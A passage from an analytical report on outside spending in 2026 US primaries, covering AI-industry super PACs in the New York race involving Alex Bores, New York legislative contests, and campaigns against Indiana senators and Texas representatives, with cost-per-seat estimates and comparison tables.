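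At $18.4 million, changing one seat out of 80 is still very expensive. Even if Pulido had no chance without the money and was certain to win with it, the cost would be $9.2 million. In the example from the first section, a bill's failure was worth $200 million to a company. At $18.4 million per seat changed, that company would expect to gain more than it spent only if the seat had more than a 9.2% chance of deciding the bill. Few legislators are that likely to cast the deciding vote on any particular bill.

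The spending makes more sense if the donors wanted to influence more than one bill. A new legislator can serve for up to 12 years under California's term limits, and will vote on hundreds of bills a year about taxes, data centres, employment and other subjects. Several companies with different interests shared the cost. Grow California also plans to return in later elections, so legislators who watched the campaign against Briceño have reason to think they could be targeted next. But for a donor who wanted only to defeat an AI safety bill, District 67 would have been a very expensive way to change one vote.

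## New York, June 2026: the legislature and one congressional seat

New York Democrats chose their nominees for the state legislature and Congress on June 23. By then, outside groups had spent $9.6 million on primaries for the legislature, which has 213 seats. The two AI networks, Leading the Future and Public First, had spent more than twice that for or against one candidate for Congress, Alex Bores. Much of the legislative money was spent against campaigns that relied on volunteers, while most of the congressional money was met by spending on the other side.

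### What the spenders wanted

*DSA Dominates Albany Elections Despite Super PAC Deluge* (Garber and Bragg, 2026) reports that groups had spent $9.6 million through the day before the primary, nearly five times the total at the same point in 2024.

About half of the money went towards defeating socialists and other progressives. The Democratic Socialists of America (DSA) is a membership organisation that backs candidates in Democratic primaries. After its ally Zohran Mamdani was elected mayor of New York City in 2025, DSA ran its largest slate ever for state office. Outside groups spent $2.9 million against that slate and $1.4 million supporting moderates against progressives whom DSA had not endorsed. The donors included real estate companies, developers and people who often give to pro-Israel causes.

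The other half came from groups with narrower interests. New York Future spent the most, $2.6 million. Nearly all of that came from the betting companies FanDuel and DraftKings, which also paid for American Future's campaigns in Illinois. New York Future supported state Senator Joseph Addabbo, who wants to legalise online casino games and chairs the committee that oversees gambling. It mostly opposed DSA candidates, but also supported a progressive, Eli Northrup, for an open Assembly seat in Manhattan.

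The delivery company DoorDash funded a committee that spent $885,000. City & State's *A cheat sheet to super PACs in the 2026 New York primaries* (2026) suggests that the company wanted friendly relations with legislators who were considering regulations. A committee that supports charter schools spent $752,000, mostly to protect moderate incumbents. Its largest donor in the past was Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor.

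Meta entered one race, supporting Nathaniel Hezekiah for an open Assembly seat in Queens through Making Our Tomorrow, the committee it used in Illinois. Hezekiah won by 32 points. City & State could not find a clear reason for Meta's interest, but noted that Hezekiah had long worked for Gregory Meeks, a powerful member of Congress. The betting, delivery and charter school committees also supported Hezekiah, so Meta deserves only a small part of the credit. Few of these donors seem to have been thinking about AI bills, but their results still show how money can affect races of this size.

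### How the socialist slate did

Eight of the nine DSA candidates whom Garber and Bragg discuss had come first by the mid-July count in SRC Law Offices' *2026 Primary Results* (2026). Four of them beat sitting Assembly members. One of those four, Maurice Brown of Syracuse, led a 28-year incumbent by only 104 votes, but most of the others won by at least 10 percentage points.

Businesses that spread their money more widely did better than this suggests. Four of DoorDash's six candidates won, as did four of the five whom the charter school committee supported. Three incumbents backed by these groups lost, all to DSA challengers. As in Texas, several of the winners were incumbents who probably needed no help. But Patrick Martinez, a DoorDash candidate for an open seat, led by only seven votes before a recount confirmed his win, so spending that persuaded even a few voters could have decided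 his race.

The table compares some of the outside spending with the number of ballots, estimated from SRC Law Offices' vote totals and percentages.

| Democratic primary | Outside spending | Ballots cast | Spending per ballot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comptroller, statewide | $449,000 on the whole race | 939,800 | $0.48 | Incumbent won by 42.5 points |
| Assembly, district 69 | $705,000 by one committee, for Stephanie Ruskay | 25,700 | $27 | Ruskay lost by 20.4 points |
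| Senate, district 13 | $781,000 by one committee, for Jessica González-Rojas | 13,800 | $56 | González-Rojas won by 10.5 points |
| Assembly, district 70 | more than $900,000, against Conrad Blackburn | 14,100 | at least $64 | Blackburn lost by 7.9 points |
| Congress, 12th district | $21.3 million by the two AI networks, for or against Alex Bores | 102,900 | $207 | Bores lost by 4.2 points |

Blackburn was the only one of the nine DSA candidates to lose, and groups spent more against him than against any of the others. If the rest of the $2.9 million went against the other eight, they faced an average of about $250,000 each. The incumbent, Jordan Wright, would have lost if 558 of his voters had chosen Blackburn, so the spending could have won him the race even if it took $1,600 to win over each of those voters. This is some evidence that enough money can hold off an organised challenger.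 But donors may have spent the most in Wright's race because they already thought he could win.

Assemblymember Stefani Zinerman of Brooklyn also had substantial help and lost by 21 points to Eon Huntley, a DSA candidate. One committee raised $340,000 to support her, and DoorDash and a carpenters' union also backed her. At the mail experiments' rough price of $120 per voter, that money would move about 2,800 people. Zinerman would have won if 1,560 of Huntley's voters had switched to her. Either she would have lost by even more without the help, or votes in her district cost far more than $120 each.

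### What volunteers do to the price

Gustavo Gordillo, co-chair of New York City DSA, credited the victories to the organisation's volunteers, saying the incumbents "just were not able to keep up". He has an obvious interest in that explanation, and nobody ran an experiment to test it. Mamdani's popularity could also explain some of the wins. Still, there are good reasons to expect volunteers to make a seat more expensive.

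A local organisation can raise both the swing an outside group needs (*s*) and the price of each voter (*k*) in the second section's equation, *C* = *N* × *s* × *k*. If volunteers bring 500 extra supporters to the polls, an outside group has to persuade 250 voters to switch to cancel that gain, because each switch changes the margin by two. That costs $30,000 at $120 per voter, or $460,000 at $1,840, the rough price per voter in California's District 67.

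The cost per voter rises because fewer people can still be persuaded. A voter who has discussed the election with a neighbour already has some idea of who the candidate is when the first hostile mailer arrives. New York's closed primaries also hurt business-backed moderates, who cannot get votes from independents and Republicans as they can in California.

A super PAC can hire its own canvassers for relatively little money. González-Rojas said her state Senate campaign knocked on more than 50,000 doors. If paid canvassers earned $25 an hour and reached 15 doors an hour, 50,000 doors would cost about $83,000 in wages, little more than a tenth of what one committee spent on her behalf. Hiring hundreds of people who live nearby and care who wins is much harder. DSA had years to find such people, since it elected its first New York legislator in 2018 and had just been through Mamdani's campaign.

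The state also matches small donations with public money, as New York City does, which helps candidates without rich supporters. An unnamed strategist told Garber and Bragg that the state programme may have encouraged super PACs, because it came with lower limits on direct donations. Donors who want a legislator's gratitude then have to spend independently.

### The defeat of Jessica Ramos

The race in Queens between Senator Jessica Ramos and Assemblymember Jessica González-Rojas is the clearest case of outside money helping to unseat an incumbent. One week before the primary, a Delaware corporation called Progress for New York gave $850,000 to a new super PAC of the same name. This was apparently the largest donation ever to a New York committee focused on a single legislative primary (Garber and Bragg, 2026, *Mystery Donor Spends Record-Breaking $850K on Jessica Ramos’s Senate Challenger*).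 The super PAC spent $781,300 that day on television, mail and phone advertising. González-Rojas's own campaign had $236,400 left, and Ramos's had $181,100.

Nobody has established who provided the money. Ramos accused Steve Cohen, the owner of the New York Mets, of providing it because she had opposed his plan for a casino in Queens. A spokesperson for the casino did not answer questions about the donation. Alex Camarda of Reinvent Albany, a government reform group, argued that hiding a donor behind a shell company would break state law, which requires donors to give in their true names.

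If Ramos is right, this was punishment for a policy position, though not one on technology. The casino had won approval the year before despite her opposition, so punishing her could have benefited the spender only through later decisions or by making other legislators more cautious. In the targeting inequality, that second benefit is *F*.

Ramos lost by 1,452 votes and would have won if 727 of González-Rojas's voters had chosen her instead. The $781,300 could therefore have decided the race even if persuading each voter cost $1,070. At $120 per voter, it would have moved about 6,500 people, slightly more than González-Rojas's total vote, so the real effect must have been much smaller.

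Ramos was in trouble before the money arrived. She had angered many progressives by endorsing former governor Andrew Cuomo over Mamdani in the 2025 mayoral primary. González-Rojas had the support of the state's attorney general and the progressive Working Families Party, whose own super PAC advertised against Ramos. Powelson reports in *Jessica Ramos loses reelection bid* that Ramos blamed the late money and a third candidate, Hiram Monserrate, for taking Spanish-speaking voters from her. Monserrate received 1,966 votes, more than the margin between Ramos and González-Rojas. The money may have changed the result, but a donor could not expect the same success against an incumbent without these problems.

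### Whether the money came too late

Jeff Leb, a strategist who runs a super PAC that supports moderates, told Garber and Bragg that the lesson of DSA's victories was "that late spending isn't enough", not that spending is useless. He also said that more clients were noticing how cheaply they could influence state races compared with congressional ones. Leb would benefit if donors started earlier and spent more, but a congressional race on the same day gives his view some support.

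Representative Adriano Espaillat, the incumbent in the 13th District, had seemed fairly safe in the spring, according to City & State (2026). By early June, polls showed him nearly tied with Darializa Avila Chevalier, a DSA challenger whom Mamdani had endorsed on May 28. The Progressive Unity Fund then focused entirely on the race and spent more than $1.8 million on advertisements supporting Espaillat or attacking Avila Chevalier. Espaillat lost by 2,326 votes. To change the result, the group would have needed to win over another 1,164 of Avila Chevalier's voters, which it might have done if it had started earlier.

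Late money has also backed a winning candidate. In a special election for a Manhattan City Council seat that April, a super PAC with ties to Cuomo's allies spent a six-figure sum in the last week, more than all the candidates combined had raised by the previous month (Garber 2026, *Cuomo Allies Pour Money Into Race Against Lindsey Boylan*). The super PAC's candidate, Carl Wilson, won. The campaign for González-Rojas was just as late.

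Late spending therefore failed in some races but not all. It seems to work better when it adds to a strong local campaign, or when neither side has had long to organise, as in a special election. It does worse against an opponent whose volunteers have spent months talking to voters. Starting earlier would give a super PAC more time to reach voters, but would also give the other side time to raise money and reply.

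### How the Bores race grew

Assembly member Alex Bores, a former computer engineer, wrote the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. He then ran for Congress in Manhattan's 12th District, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. In November 2025, Leading the Future promised to stop him because of his work on the bill. An early advertisement warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" (WYSU, 2026). Meta's advertisement for Hancock in Texas, by contrast, had not mentioned AI.

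The table shows how spending grew on each side. The first two amounts for Bores cover only Public First's network, while the last two include other groups.

| Date in 2026 | Against Bores, by Leading the Future | For Bores |
|---|---|---|
| February 19 | $1.1 million | $450,000 |
| Early March | $1.95 million | $602,000 |
| June 17 | $7.6 million | more than $10 million, plus $3.5 million pledged |
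| Whole primary | $8 million | more than $18 million |

In February, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) described Public First's $450,000 as a response to the $1.1 million in attacks. If the attacks had stopped there, they would have cost about $11 per ballot cast in June, less than Think Big spent per ballot on either of its candidates in Illinois. In early March, Leading the Future was still outspending Public First by more than three to one, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*.

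By June 17, the balance had reversed. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that groups with some funding from Anthropic had spent more than $10 million supporting Bores. Another $3.5 million came from Chris Larsen, the cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor behind Grow California. Larsen told The New York Times that Leading the Future's attacks had disgusted him and that he wanted to be a counterweight. Grow California had just helped defeat Ada Briceño, who had called for regulating AI, so the attacks brought Larsen into this race more than any general support for regulation did.

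Published totals for the race differ because they cover different groups. Sledge counts only the two AI networks, which spent $21.3 million on the race, or 42% of their spending on congressional primaries in 2026. Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* puts spending for Bores at more than $18 million, including roughly $12 million from Public First. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counts $27 million in total, with $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him.

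Even the $27 million leaves out the super PAC Stand for New York, the main group supporting Micah Lasher, the Assembly member who won. Bloomberg, Lasher's former boss, gave it $10 million. Adding his gift to the spending for and against Bores brings the total to at least $36 million, or about $350 per ballot, roughly three times as much as in California's District 67.

### Who could claim the result

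Lasher received 40,106 votes and Bores 35,822, so Bores would have won if 2,143 of Lasher's voters had chosen him instead. Leading the Future's $8 million could have decided the race even if it cost $3,700 to turn each of those voters away from Bores. Bloomberg's $10 million could have decided it even at almost $4,700 per voter. We therefore cannot tell from the margin which donor's spending decided the race.

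Lasher was a strong candidate with or without Leading the Future's help. Nadler endorsed him, he had worked for many of the city's leading politicians, and he was already well ahead in prediction markets in March. He faced attacks too. Nuestro PAC, which says it supports Latino interests, spent more than $3 million against him. City & State traced a recent donation to one of the PAC's funders to a fund belonging to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and suggested the spending might be part of the same fight over AI.

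Voters also had plenty of information besides the mailers. The candidates included Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, and George Conway, a well-known critic of President Trump, and reporters across the country covered the race for months.

The attacks may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports regulation, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). In March, Leading the Future's own poll had him at 11% and Public First's had him at 20%. An Emerson College poll in May had him level with Lasher, and he finished with almost 35%. The attacks gave journalists a story about a little-known legislator fighting a rich industry. But his rise coincided with most of the $18 million in advertising for him, so it is impossible to tell how much of it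 came from a backlash against the attacks and how much from the advertising.

Neither network got what it paid for. Public First backed Bores, who lost. Leading the Future opposed him, but the winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supported a moratorium on building data centres. Lasher said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either AI company. Both leading candidates supported the law, so *p* in the targeting inequality was close to zero, even if the attacks made Bores lose. Dean Ball, whom OpenAI had just hired to lead its work on strategic futures, wrote the next day that it wasn't "crazy to argue" that Leading the Future should have backed Bores.

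### What a reply costs

A rival's money can quickly make a cheap seat expensive. Suppose two candidates in a small primary each have $100,000, and each one's chance of winning equals that candidate's share of all the money in the race, so each starts at 50%. An outside group then adds $200,000 for one of them, who now has $300,000 of the $400,000 and a 75% chance. The group has spent $200,000 to raise that candidate's chance by 25 percentage points, which is $800,000 per expected seat changed.

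If a rival group then gives the other candidate $200,000, both candidates are back at 50%. The first group would have to spend $800,000 in total, instead of $200,000, to restore its candidate's 75% chance. If it expected the rival to match every dollar, it would have no reason to spend anything. But if only the rival spends, the first group's candidate has $100,000 against $300,000 and only a 25% chance. This helps explain why both sides kept adding money in the 12th District. Real elections don't follow such a simple rule, and at $350 per ballot most of the advertising on both sides was probably wasted.

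Whether anyone spends money to counter an attack depends partly on how much warning they get. Leading the Future named Bores as its target seven months before the primary, and its opponents used that time to raise more than twice as much as it spent. Progress for New York gave Ramos's supporters one week's warning. A legislative primary also attracts fewer wealthy donors than a famous race in Manhattan, so donors are less likely to match the spending on an attack there.

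The $8 million that Leading the Future spent on Bores would have paid for ten campaigns the size of the one against Ramos. City & State's list of committees active in the state legislative primaries includes none from either AI network. An AI company that attacked a legislator in those primaries might have faced no well-funded opponent, at least the first time.

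## Indiana and Texas: spending against whole blocs of legislators

Leading the Future singled out Bores, an author of one law. A spender who wants to reverse a vote won by a comfortable majority has to change many seats at once, and no technology company is known to have tried that in a state legislature. Allies of President Trump tried it in Indiana in 2026, after Republican senators refused to redraw the state's congressional districts. Governor Greg Abbott had done the same in Texas in 2024, after Republican representatives voted against school vouchers. In both disputes, which did not concern technology, the spenders attacked incumbents of their own party over a recorded vote. Legislators who vote for an AI safety bill would face the same kind of threat.

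### Which senators could be reached

Republicans held seven of Indiana's nine US House seats in 2025, and Trump wanted a new map that could give them all nine. Before the state Senate voted that December, he threatened to support primary challengers against anyone who opposed the map. The Senate rejected it by 31 votes to 19, although Republicans held 40 of the 50 seats and Trump had won the state by 19 points, according to Bloomberg Government's *Indiana Loss Signals Bigger Problems for Trump* (2025). All ten Democrats and 21 Republicans voted against the map. A bill needs 26 votes to pass the chamber, according to Heartland Signal's *Indiana senators who opposed redistricting wiped out by Trump backed challengers* (2026), so the map fell seven votes short.

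Indiana's senators serve four-year terms, and only half of the 50 seats were up in 2026, according to PBS's *Live results Indiana state primaries*. Ten of the 21 Republican opponents held one of those seats. The other eleven, including the Senate's leader, Rodric Bray, do not face voters until 2028. Ballotpedia's *Record high number of Republican senators lose Indiana primaries* (2026) reports that two of the ten, Eric Bassler and Kyle Walker, did not run again. That left eight incumbents to defeat and two open seats.

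These staggered terms meant that Trump's side had to gain seven of ten seats to pass the map. If the whole Senate had been up for election, seven of 21 would have been enough. If an attack had a 30% chance of changing any one seat and the races were independent, the chance of gaining at least seven seats would be about 45% with 21 targets and 1% with ten. Real races are not independent, because a national mood or a popular endorsement affects all of them, and attacking 21 senators would cost about twice as much as attacking ten. Even so, a spender with only a modest effect on each race has little chance of overcoming a large bloc when half its members are not up for election.

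### Six of the eight lost

Election-night reports from May differ on how many incumbents lost. Oppenheim (2026), in *Trump-backed candidates beat at least 5 of 7 Indiana GOP senators*, counted only incumbents whose challengers Trump had endorsed. One race was too close to call, with Senator Spencer Deery leading Paula Copenhaver by three votes.

In August the state's Recount Commission threw out six ballots for Deery because they lacked a county clerk's stamp or signature. That put Copenhaver ahead by 6,332 votes to 6,329, according to Odendahl (2026) in *One Heartbeat Away*. The Indiana Supreme Court overruled the commission on September 10 and ordered it to certify Deery as the winner, by 6,335 to 6,332. That made the final count six defeated and two renominated (Deery and Greg Goode), Davies (2026) reported in *Indiana Supreme Court rules Sen. Spencer Deery winner in 3-vote Republican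 primary*. A seventh Republican senator also lost a primary but had not voted against the map.

Each of the six winning challengers received at least 56% of the vote in preliminary counts, according to Governing's *Trump-Backed Wins Remake Indiana’s Political Landscape* (2026). The defeated incumbents included Travis Holdman, one of the Senate's senior Republicans, and Jim Buck, who had been in the legislature since 1994.

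### What each defeat cost

Indiana's state Senate primaries are usually cheap. Candidates and groups spent about $250,000 on advertising for state Senate races in 2024, according to the tracking firm AdImpact. In the 2026 primaries they spent $13.5 million, about 54 times as much. Buck told NPR that he had once spent $150,000 on a campaign and thought it was big money. His opponents, he said, had now spent more than $1 million against him (Michigan Public, *After Republicans blocked Indiana redistricting, millions poured in to defeat them*).

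The cost per senator defeated depends on which spending counts.

| Spending counted | Total | Per senator defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising by groups that opposed the incumbents | at least $8 million | $1.3 million |
| The same, plus the Club for Growth's campaign, mostly mail | about $10 million | $1.7 million |
| All advertising, including the incumbents' own | $13.5 million | $2.3 million |

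The first row is the closest to what an attacker would have to pay, but it is probably too low. IPM Newsroom's *Trump-backed candidates win majority of Republican primary races for Indiana Senate* (2026) puts spending by Trump's allies at at least $8.3 million. AdImpact's figures for two groups aligned with US Senator Jim Banks alone total $9 million, although some of that may have gone to other races. Adding the Club for Growth's $2 million brings that to $11 million, or $1.8 million per senator defeated.

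Few of these incumbents would have lost without the campaign. Ballotpedia has tracked Indiana's primaries since 2010, and no more than one Republican senator had lost in any previous year. If one of the six would have lost anyway, the campaign changed five seats, at $1.6 million to $2.2 million each. Changing the seat in California's District 67 cost about $18.4 million if the earlier guess about Pulido's chances is right, even though Pulido was running for an open seat.

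### Separating the money from Trump's endorsement

Much of the difference probably comes from Trump. Dan Dernulc lost by 54 points, according to Decision Desk HQ's *What happened last night* (2026), so he would have needed more than a quarter of the voters in his primary to switch to him. The most precise experiments in primaries found effects of about one point. A million dollars of advertising may do more than a single mail campaign, but it is unlikely to have moved a quarter of the voters by itself.

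The advertising also told voters about Trump's endorsement, which made the advertisements more persuasive. Six of Trump's candidates posed for photographs with him in the Oval Office in March, and the groups supporting them used the photographs in television advertisements and mailers. A voter who had never heard of a challenger could learn from one mailer that the president supported that person.

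Trump began helping the challengers before any ads ran. Copenhaver said one of his political advisers called her in January. Marty Obst, the consultant who had led the push for redistricting, told NPR that outside groups worked with Trump's political team to recruit the challengers. A company that wanted to remove eight incumbents would have to find eight plausible candidates itself, and then explain to voters why they should care.

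The spenders in Indiana could also attack the senators for the vote itself. Ballotpedia quotes reporting that early advertisements accused the senators of opposing "President Trump’s plan to remove liberal Democrats from Congress" and attacked their votes on gasoline and property taxes. Most Republican primary voters would probably dislike that opposition. An AI company could hardly attack a senator for voting to make AI developers report safety incidents, since most voters would probably approve of that vote. It would have to attack the senator over something else, as Fairshake did with La Shawn Ford in Illinois.

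One race is a partial test of money without Trump's endorsement. Decision Desk HQ reports that Trump endorsed challengers to seven of the eight senators, while Governor Mike Braun and Lieutenant Governor Micah Beckwith supported the challenger to the eighth, Rick Niemeyer. The Washington Examiner's *Trump gets revenge in Indiana as most redistricting rebels fall* does not include Niemeyer in its list of senators beaten by Trump's endorsed candidates. Governing reports that Trump endorsed all six winning challengers, but PBS also lists only seven districts.

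Niemeyer lost by a double-digit margin anyway. This suggests that a formal endorsement from Trump was not essential, but it doesn't show that money was enough. The governor had endorsed Niemeyer's challenger, and on the day of the primary Trump included the challenger among "eight Great Patriots" running against disloyal incumbents. Voters who followed the dispute would have known which side the president was on.

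The two survivors show that a challenger could lose even with both heavy spending and Trump's endorsement. Deery's race was the most expensive of the seven with a Trump-endorsed challenger. Groups led by Banks and Braun spent more than $2.2 million on advertisements attacking him, according to PBS, or about $174 for each of the 12,667 ballots that counted. Deery spent roughly $815,000 on advertising, compared with $142,000 on his entire 2022 campaign. Copenhaver would have won if two of Deery's voters had switched to her. His opponents may have spent the most on this race because they knew it was close.

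The attacks also brought some voters to Deery's side. One man told him at a polling place that he had voted for a Republican only once before, but had chosen Deery "because of all the negative ads". In Indiana, people who usually vote for Democrats can ask for a Republican ballot, although the law says that they should mostly support Republican candidates in general elections. Deery won by three votes, so a handful of these voters could have saved his seat.

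Goode won by 17 points against two challengers. Decision Desk HQ suggests that his work for Todd Young, the state's other US senator, helped him, and that his challengers, who had the same surname, split the opposition. But Dernulc also had more than one opponent and lost badly.

We can only guess at the effect of the endorsement. Suppose that $1 million per race, without help from a popular politician, raised each challenger's chance of winning by 10 to 20 percentage points. Each seat changed would then cost $5 million to $10 million, several times what Trump's allies paid. Changing the seven votes the map needed would cost $35 million to $70 million, if there were enough seats to target. A company might think that worthwhile for a law that applied to its whole business, but the $1.3 million in the table would be a poor guide to the price.

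### A defence spread over eight races

Bray spent at least $3.5 million from campaign funds he controlled to defend his colleagues. That was more than groups spent attacking Deery, but it was split among eight senators, or about $440,000 each. The attackers spent at least $1 million on each senator.

An attack on many legislators can therefore overwhelm allies who could have protected any one of them. In New York's 12th District, donors who disliked the attacks on Bores had seven months to support a single candidate. Defenders of a bloc have to divide their money before they know which races will be close. Attackers must do the same, but they choose whom to attack and can move money to the races that are going well.

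Mitch Daniels, a former governor, also campaigned for the Indiana senators, and Mike Pence, the former vice president and Indiana governor, endorsed Buck. Buck still lost his 2026 Republican primary, in which Trump had more influence than either Daniels or Pence.

### The map still lacks the votes

The campaign came too late to change the map for the 2026 elections, so its practical value depended on later votes. After the primaries, Trump's side appeared to have just enough seats. The 19 senators who had supported the map, six successful challengers and Jeff Ellington, the Trump-backed winner of an open seat, added up to 26. Heartland Signal wrote that Braun would probably have the votes in 2027. Decision Desk HQ estimated about 25 votes and warned that Democrats might win some Republican seats in November.

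The day after the election, Puente's *Blue Wave Comes Ashore in Indiana* put the Democratic gain in the state Senate at four seats. Focal News' *Indiana Senate Democrats, Republicans Name Leadership and Committee Chairs for 2027 Session* (2026) later reported that the party's numbers had grown by 50%, which means a gain of five, from ten seats to 15.

If Republicans have 35 seats, twelve of those belong to Goode and the eleven opponents of the map who were not up for election. That leaves at most 23 Republicans to vote for the map, or 24 by Puente's count, and a bill needs 26. Trump's allies spent at least $8 million and defeated three-quarters of the opponents they could challenge, but they still need some of those eleven to change their minds. The new Senate will not begin its main work until January 2027, so nobody knows yet whether enough of them will.

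Those eleven have reason to worry, because staggered terms only delay a primary challenge. In July, Bray, who had led the resistance to the map, announced that he would not seek another term as the Senate's leader. He wanted to protect senators who would have supported him from threats of primary challenges, according to Cassel (2026), in *Bray won't seek another term as Senate leader after redistricting fight*. The attackers thus removed him as leader without facing him in an election, since his own seat was not up for election for two more years. His colleagues chose Chris Garten to replace him after the November election, as Odendahl and Hinnefeld (2026) reported in *New Leadership, Priorities*.

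Fear also had limited effect, since 21 Republican senators ignored the threat Trump had made publicly before the December vote. The threat is much more believable after six defeats, but for senators elected in 2024, the dispute could fade or Trump's influence could decline before they are up for reelection in 2028.

### Texas put every seat on the ballot

Texas elects all 150 members of its House every two years, so every seat in a bloc is up for election at the same time. In November 2023 the House voted 84 to 63 to remove vouchers, public money that families could spend on private schooling, from a large education bill. Twenty-one Republicans voted with the Democrats. Many of these Republicans came from rural districts with few private schools, where the public schools are among the largest employers.

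Voucher supporters would have needed to change eleven of those 84 votes. Abbott, who had made vouchers his main aim for the year, set out to replace the Republicans who had opposed him. Five of the 21 did not seek re-election in 2024. Of the 16 who did, six lost in the March primary, three lost in the May runoffs, and seven won renomination.

Those nine were among the 15 Republican incumbents who lost House primaries that year. The other six had not voted against vouchers. Attorney General Ken Paxton was also campaigning against Republicans who had voted to impeach him in 2023, as many of the voucher opponents had. He may have contributed to defeats that are usually attributed to Abbott.

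Abbott's campaign spent roughly $8 million on the primaries and runoffs. In December 2023 he had received $6 million from Jeff Yass, a Pennsylvania investor who supports vouchers. Two national groups, the AFC Victory Fund and the School Freedom Fund, which is connected to the Club for Growth, added several million dollars each. Some of this money went to races that did not involve the bloc, so the amount spent against it is uncertain. If that amount was between $15 million and $25 million, each of the nine defeats cost $1.7 million to $2.8 million, somewhat more than in Indiana.

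Nine of the 16 voucher opponents lost, compared with about one in ten of the other Republican incumbents who ran that year. At that rate, one or two of the 16 would have lost anyway, so each seat changed cost about $2 million to $3.4 million.

As in Indiana, the challengers had support that no company can provide. Abbott, who was popular with Republican primary voters, campaigned for them in person, and Trump endorsed several of them. Vouchers were the reason for the attacks on incumbents, but much of the advertising accused them of being weak on border security, which was a better subject for an ad. Some incumbents complained that they had voted for Abbott's border bills.

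Yass's role in the campaign may be the most useful precedent for a technology donor. He lived in another state and had no influence with Texas primary voters, so he gave money to a governor who did. A company whose endorsement would not persuade voters may likewise be able to pay for advertising that features someone else's endorsement. It would first need to find a politician who cared enough about defeating an AI law to attack members of the same party.

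### The voucher vote in 2025

The Texas House voted on vouchers again in April 2025 and this time passed them, 85 to 63. Only two Republicans opposed the bill. The 22 additional votes came from four groups of seats.

| Change between the 2023 and 2025 votes | Votes gained |
|---|---|
| New members who had defeated voucher opponents in primaries | 9 |
| New members who replaced the five opponents who did not run again | 5 |
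| Opponents who won renomination, then voted for vouchers | 6 |
| Seats that Republicans gained from Democrats in November 2024 | 2 |

The nine primary defeats alone would have changed the 2023 result to 75 votes against vouchers and 72 in favour. The five retirements turned that into a majority of 77 to 70 for vouchers. Some of those five members may have retired to avoid a fight with Abbott, but others had different reasons, so the campaign did not cause all five retirements.

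The six members who changed their votes are the best evidence so far for the *F* term in the targeting inequality. Abbott's side got their votes even though it had failed to remove them or had not tried very hard. Gary VanDeaver, who had survived a runoff against an Abbott-backed challenger, was the only one of the seven to vote against vouchers again. If fear of another primary changed all six votes, the campaign gained 15 votes from defeats and fear, at $1 million to $1.7 million each.

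These six members may have had reasons other than fear to change sides. By 2025 the bill had 79 votes without them, so opposing it would have angered the governor without stopping the bill. The House had also passed a school funding bill the same day, which made vouchers easier to accept for members who worried about their public schools. Trump telephoned House Republicans before the debate to ask for their support. But the bill's safe majority also depended on the primaries, because it would not have existed if the nine defeated members had still been in the House.

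The opponents of vouchers began with ten votes more than they needed and lost by 22 within 17 months. Their terms were not staggered, so all their seats were up for election at once, and about a quarter of the Republicans among them did not seek re-election. A bloc with the same number of votes to spare would have been much harder to break in a single election in a chamber with staggered terms, like Indiana's Senate.

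Abbott signed the bill in May 2025. Odendahl and Hinnefeld note that Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had highlighted her opposition to vouchers, won the governor's office in November 2026. Democrats also took the House in that election. A repeal of the voucher programme would also have to pass the Senate, which Republicans still control.

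## What the races have in common and where they differ

The table lists sixteen of the year's contests, from the largest electorate to the smallest. "Per ballot" is the main outside spending divided by the votes cast in the primary. A dash means no total is available for the other side, though it may still have spent money.

| Contest | Seat | Ballots cast | Main outside spending | Outside money on the other side | Per ballot | Result |
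|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California governor | Open | 9,446,461 | nearly $22M for Mahan | about $57M for or against others | $2.33 | Sixth |
| Texas comptroller | Appointed incumbent | 2,075,347 | $495,000 for Hancock | – | $0.24 | Lost |
| US Senate, Illinois | Open | 1,256,897 | $10M against Stratton | nearly $15M | $7.96 | Stratton won |
| Illinois comptroller | Open | 1,178,210 | $1.35M for Croke | – | $1.15 | Won |
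| Texas Senate 3 | Open | 115,641 | $194,000 for Ashby | – | $1.68 | Won |
| California Assembly 12 | Open | 109,609 | nearly $4M for Lucan | – | $36 | Lost in November |
| US House, New York 12 | Open | 102,900 | $18M for Lasher or against Bores | nearly $19M | $175 | Lasher won |
| California Assembly 67 | Open | 89,596 | $9.2M for Pulido or against Briceño | about $750,000 | $103 | Pulido won |
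| US House, Illinois 8 | Open | 70,518 | $5M for Bean | – | $71 | Won |
| Illinois House 13 | Open | 26,633 | $784,000 for Braun | under $161,000 | $29 | Fourth |
| Texas House, Orr's seat | Incumbent | 23,732 | $570,000 for Orr | – | $24 | Won |
| Illinois House 12 | Open | 18,342 | $230,000 for Kendrick | – | $13 | Won |
| Illinois House 34 | Open | 16,008 | $572,000 for Kearney | under $108,000 | $36 | Lost |
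| New York Assembly 70 | Incumbent | 14,100 | over $900,000 against Blackburn | – | $64 | Blackburn lost |
| New York Senate 13 | Incumbent | 13,800 | $781,000 for González-Rojas | – | $57 | González-Rojas won |
| Indiana Senate, Deery's seat | Incumbent | 12,667 | over $2.2M against Deery | – | $174 | Deery won by 3 votes |

The Assembly counts are near-final June returns from *Democrats Annalisa Perea and Deborah Klein Lopez Frontrunners* (criticalreport, 2026). The statewide figure is the certified total from the California Secretary of State (2026). Both are higher than the partial counts from early June, which slightly lowers the spending per ballot in District 12 and the governor's race.

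The main spenders got the result they wanted in one of the four statewide contests and eight of the twelve others. Most of these races drew attention because of the money spent on them, so the proportions are a poor guide to how often outside spending succeeds in general.

### Where money seemed to work, and where it didn't

Eleven of the sixteen seats were open, and the spenders succeeded in six of those. Open seats remove the incumbent's advantage but attract more candidates. Six people ran in District 67, and Hews (2026) found that outside groups had spent about $325,000 against Ali Taj, a former mayor of Artesia who came fourth. Taj and Pulido both came from local government in neighbouring cities, so Pulido's supporters were probably trying to stop Taj from taking votes from him. Ramos and six Indiana senators lost as incumbents, but Ramos had already lost many allies, and the president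 helped the Indiana challengers.

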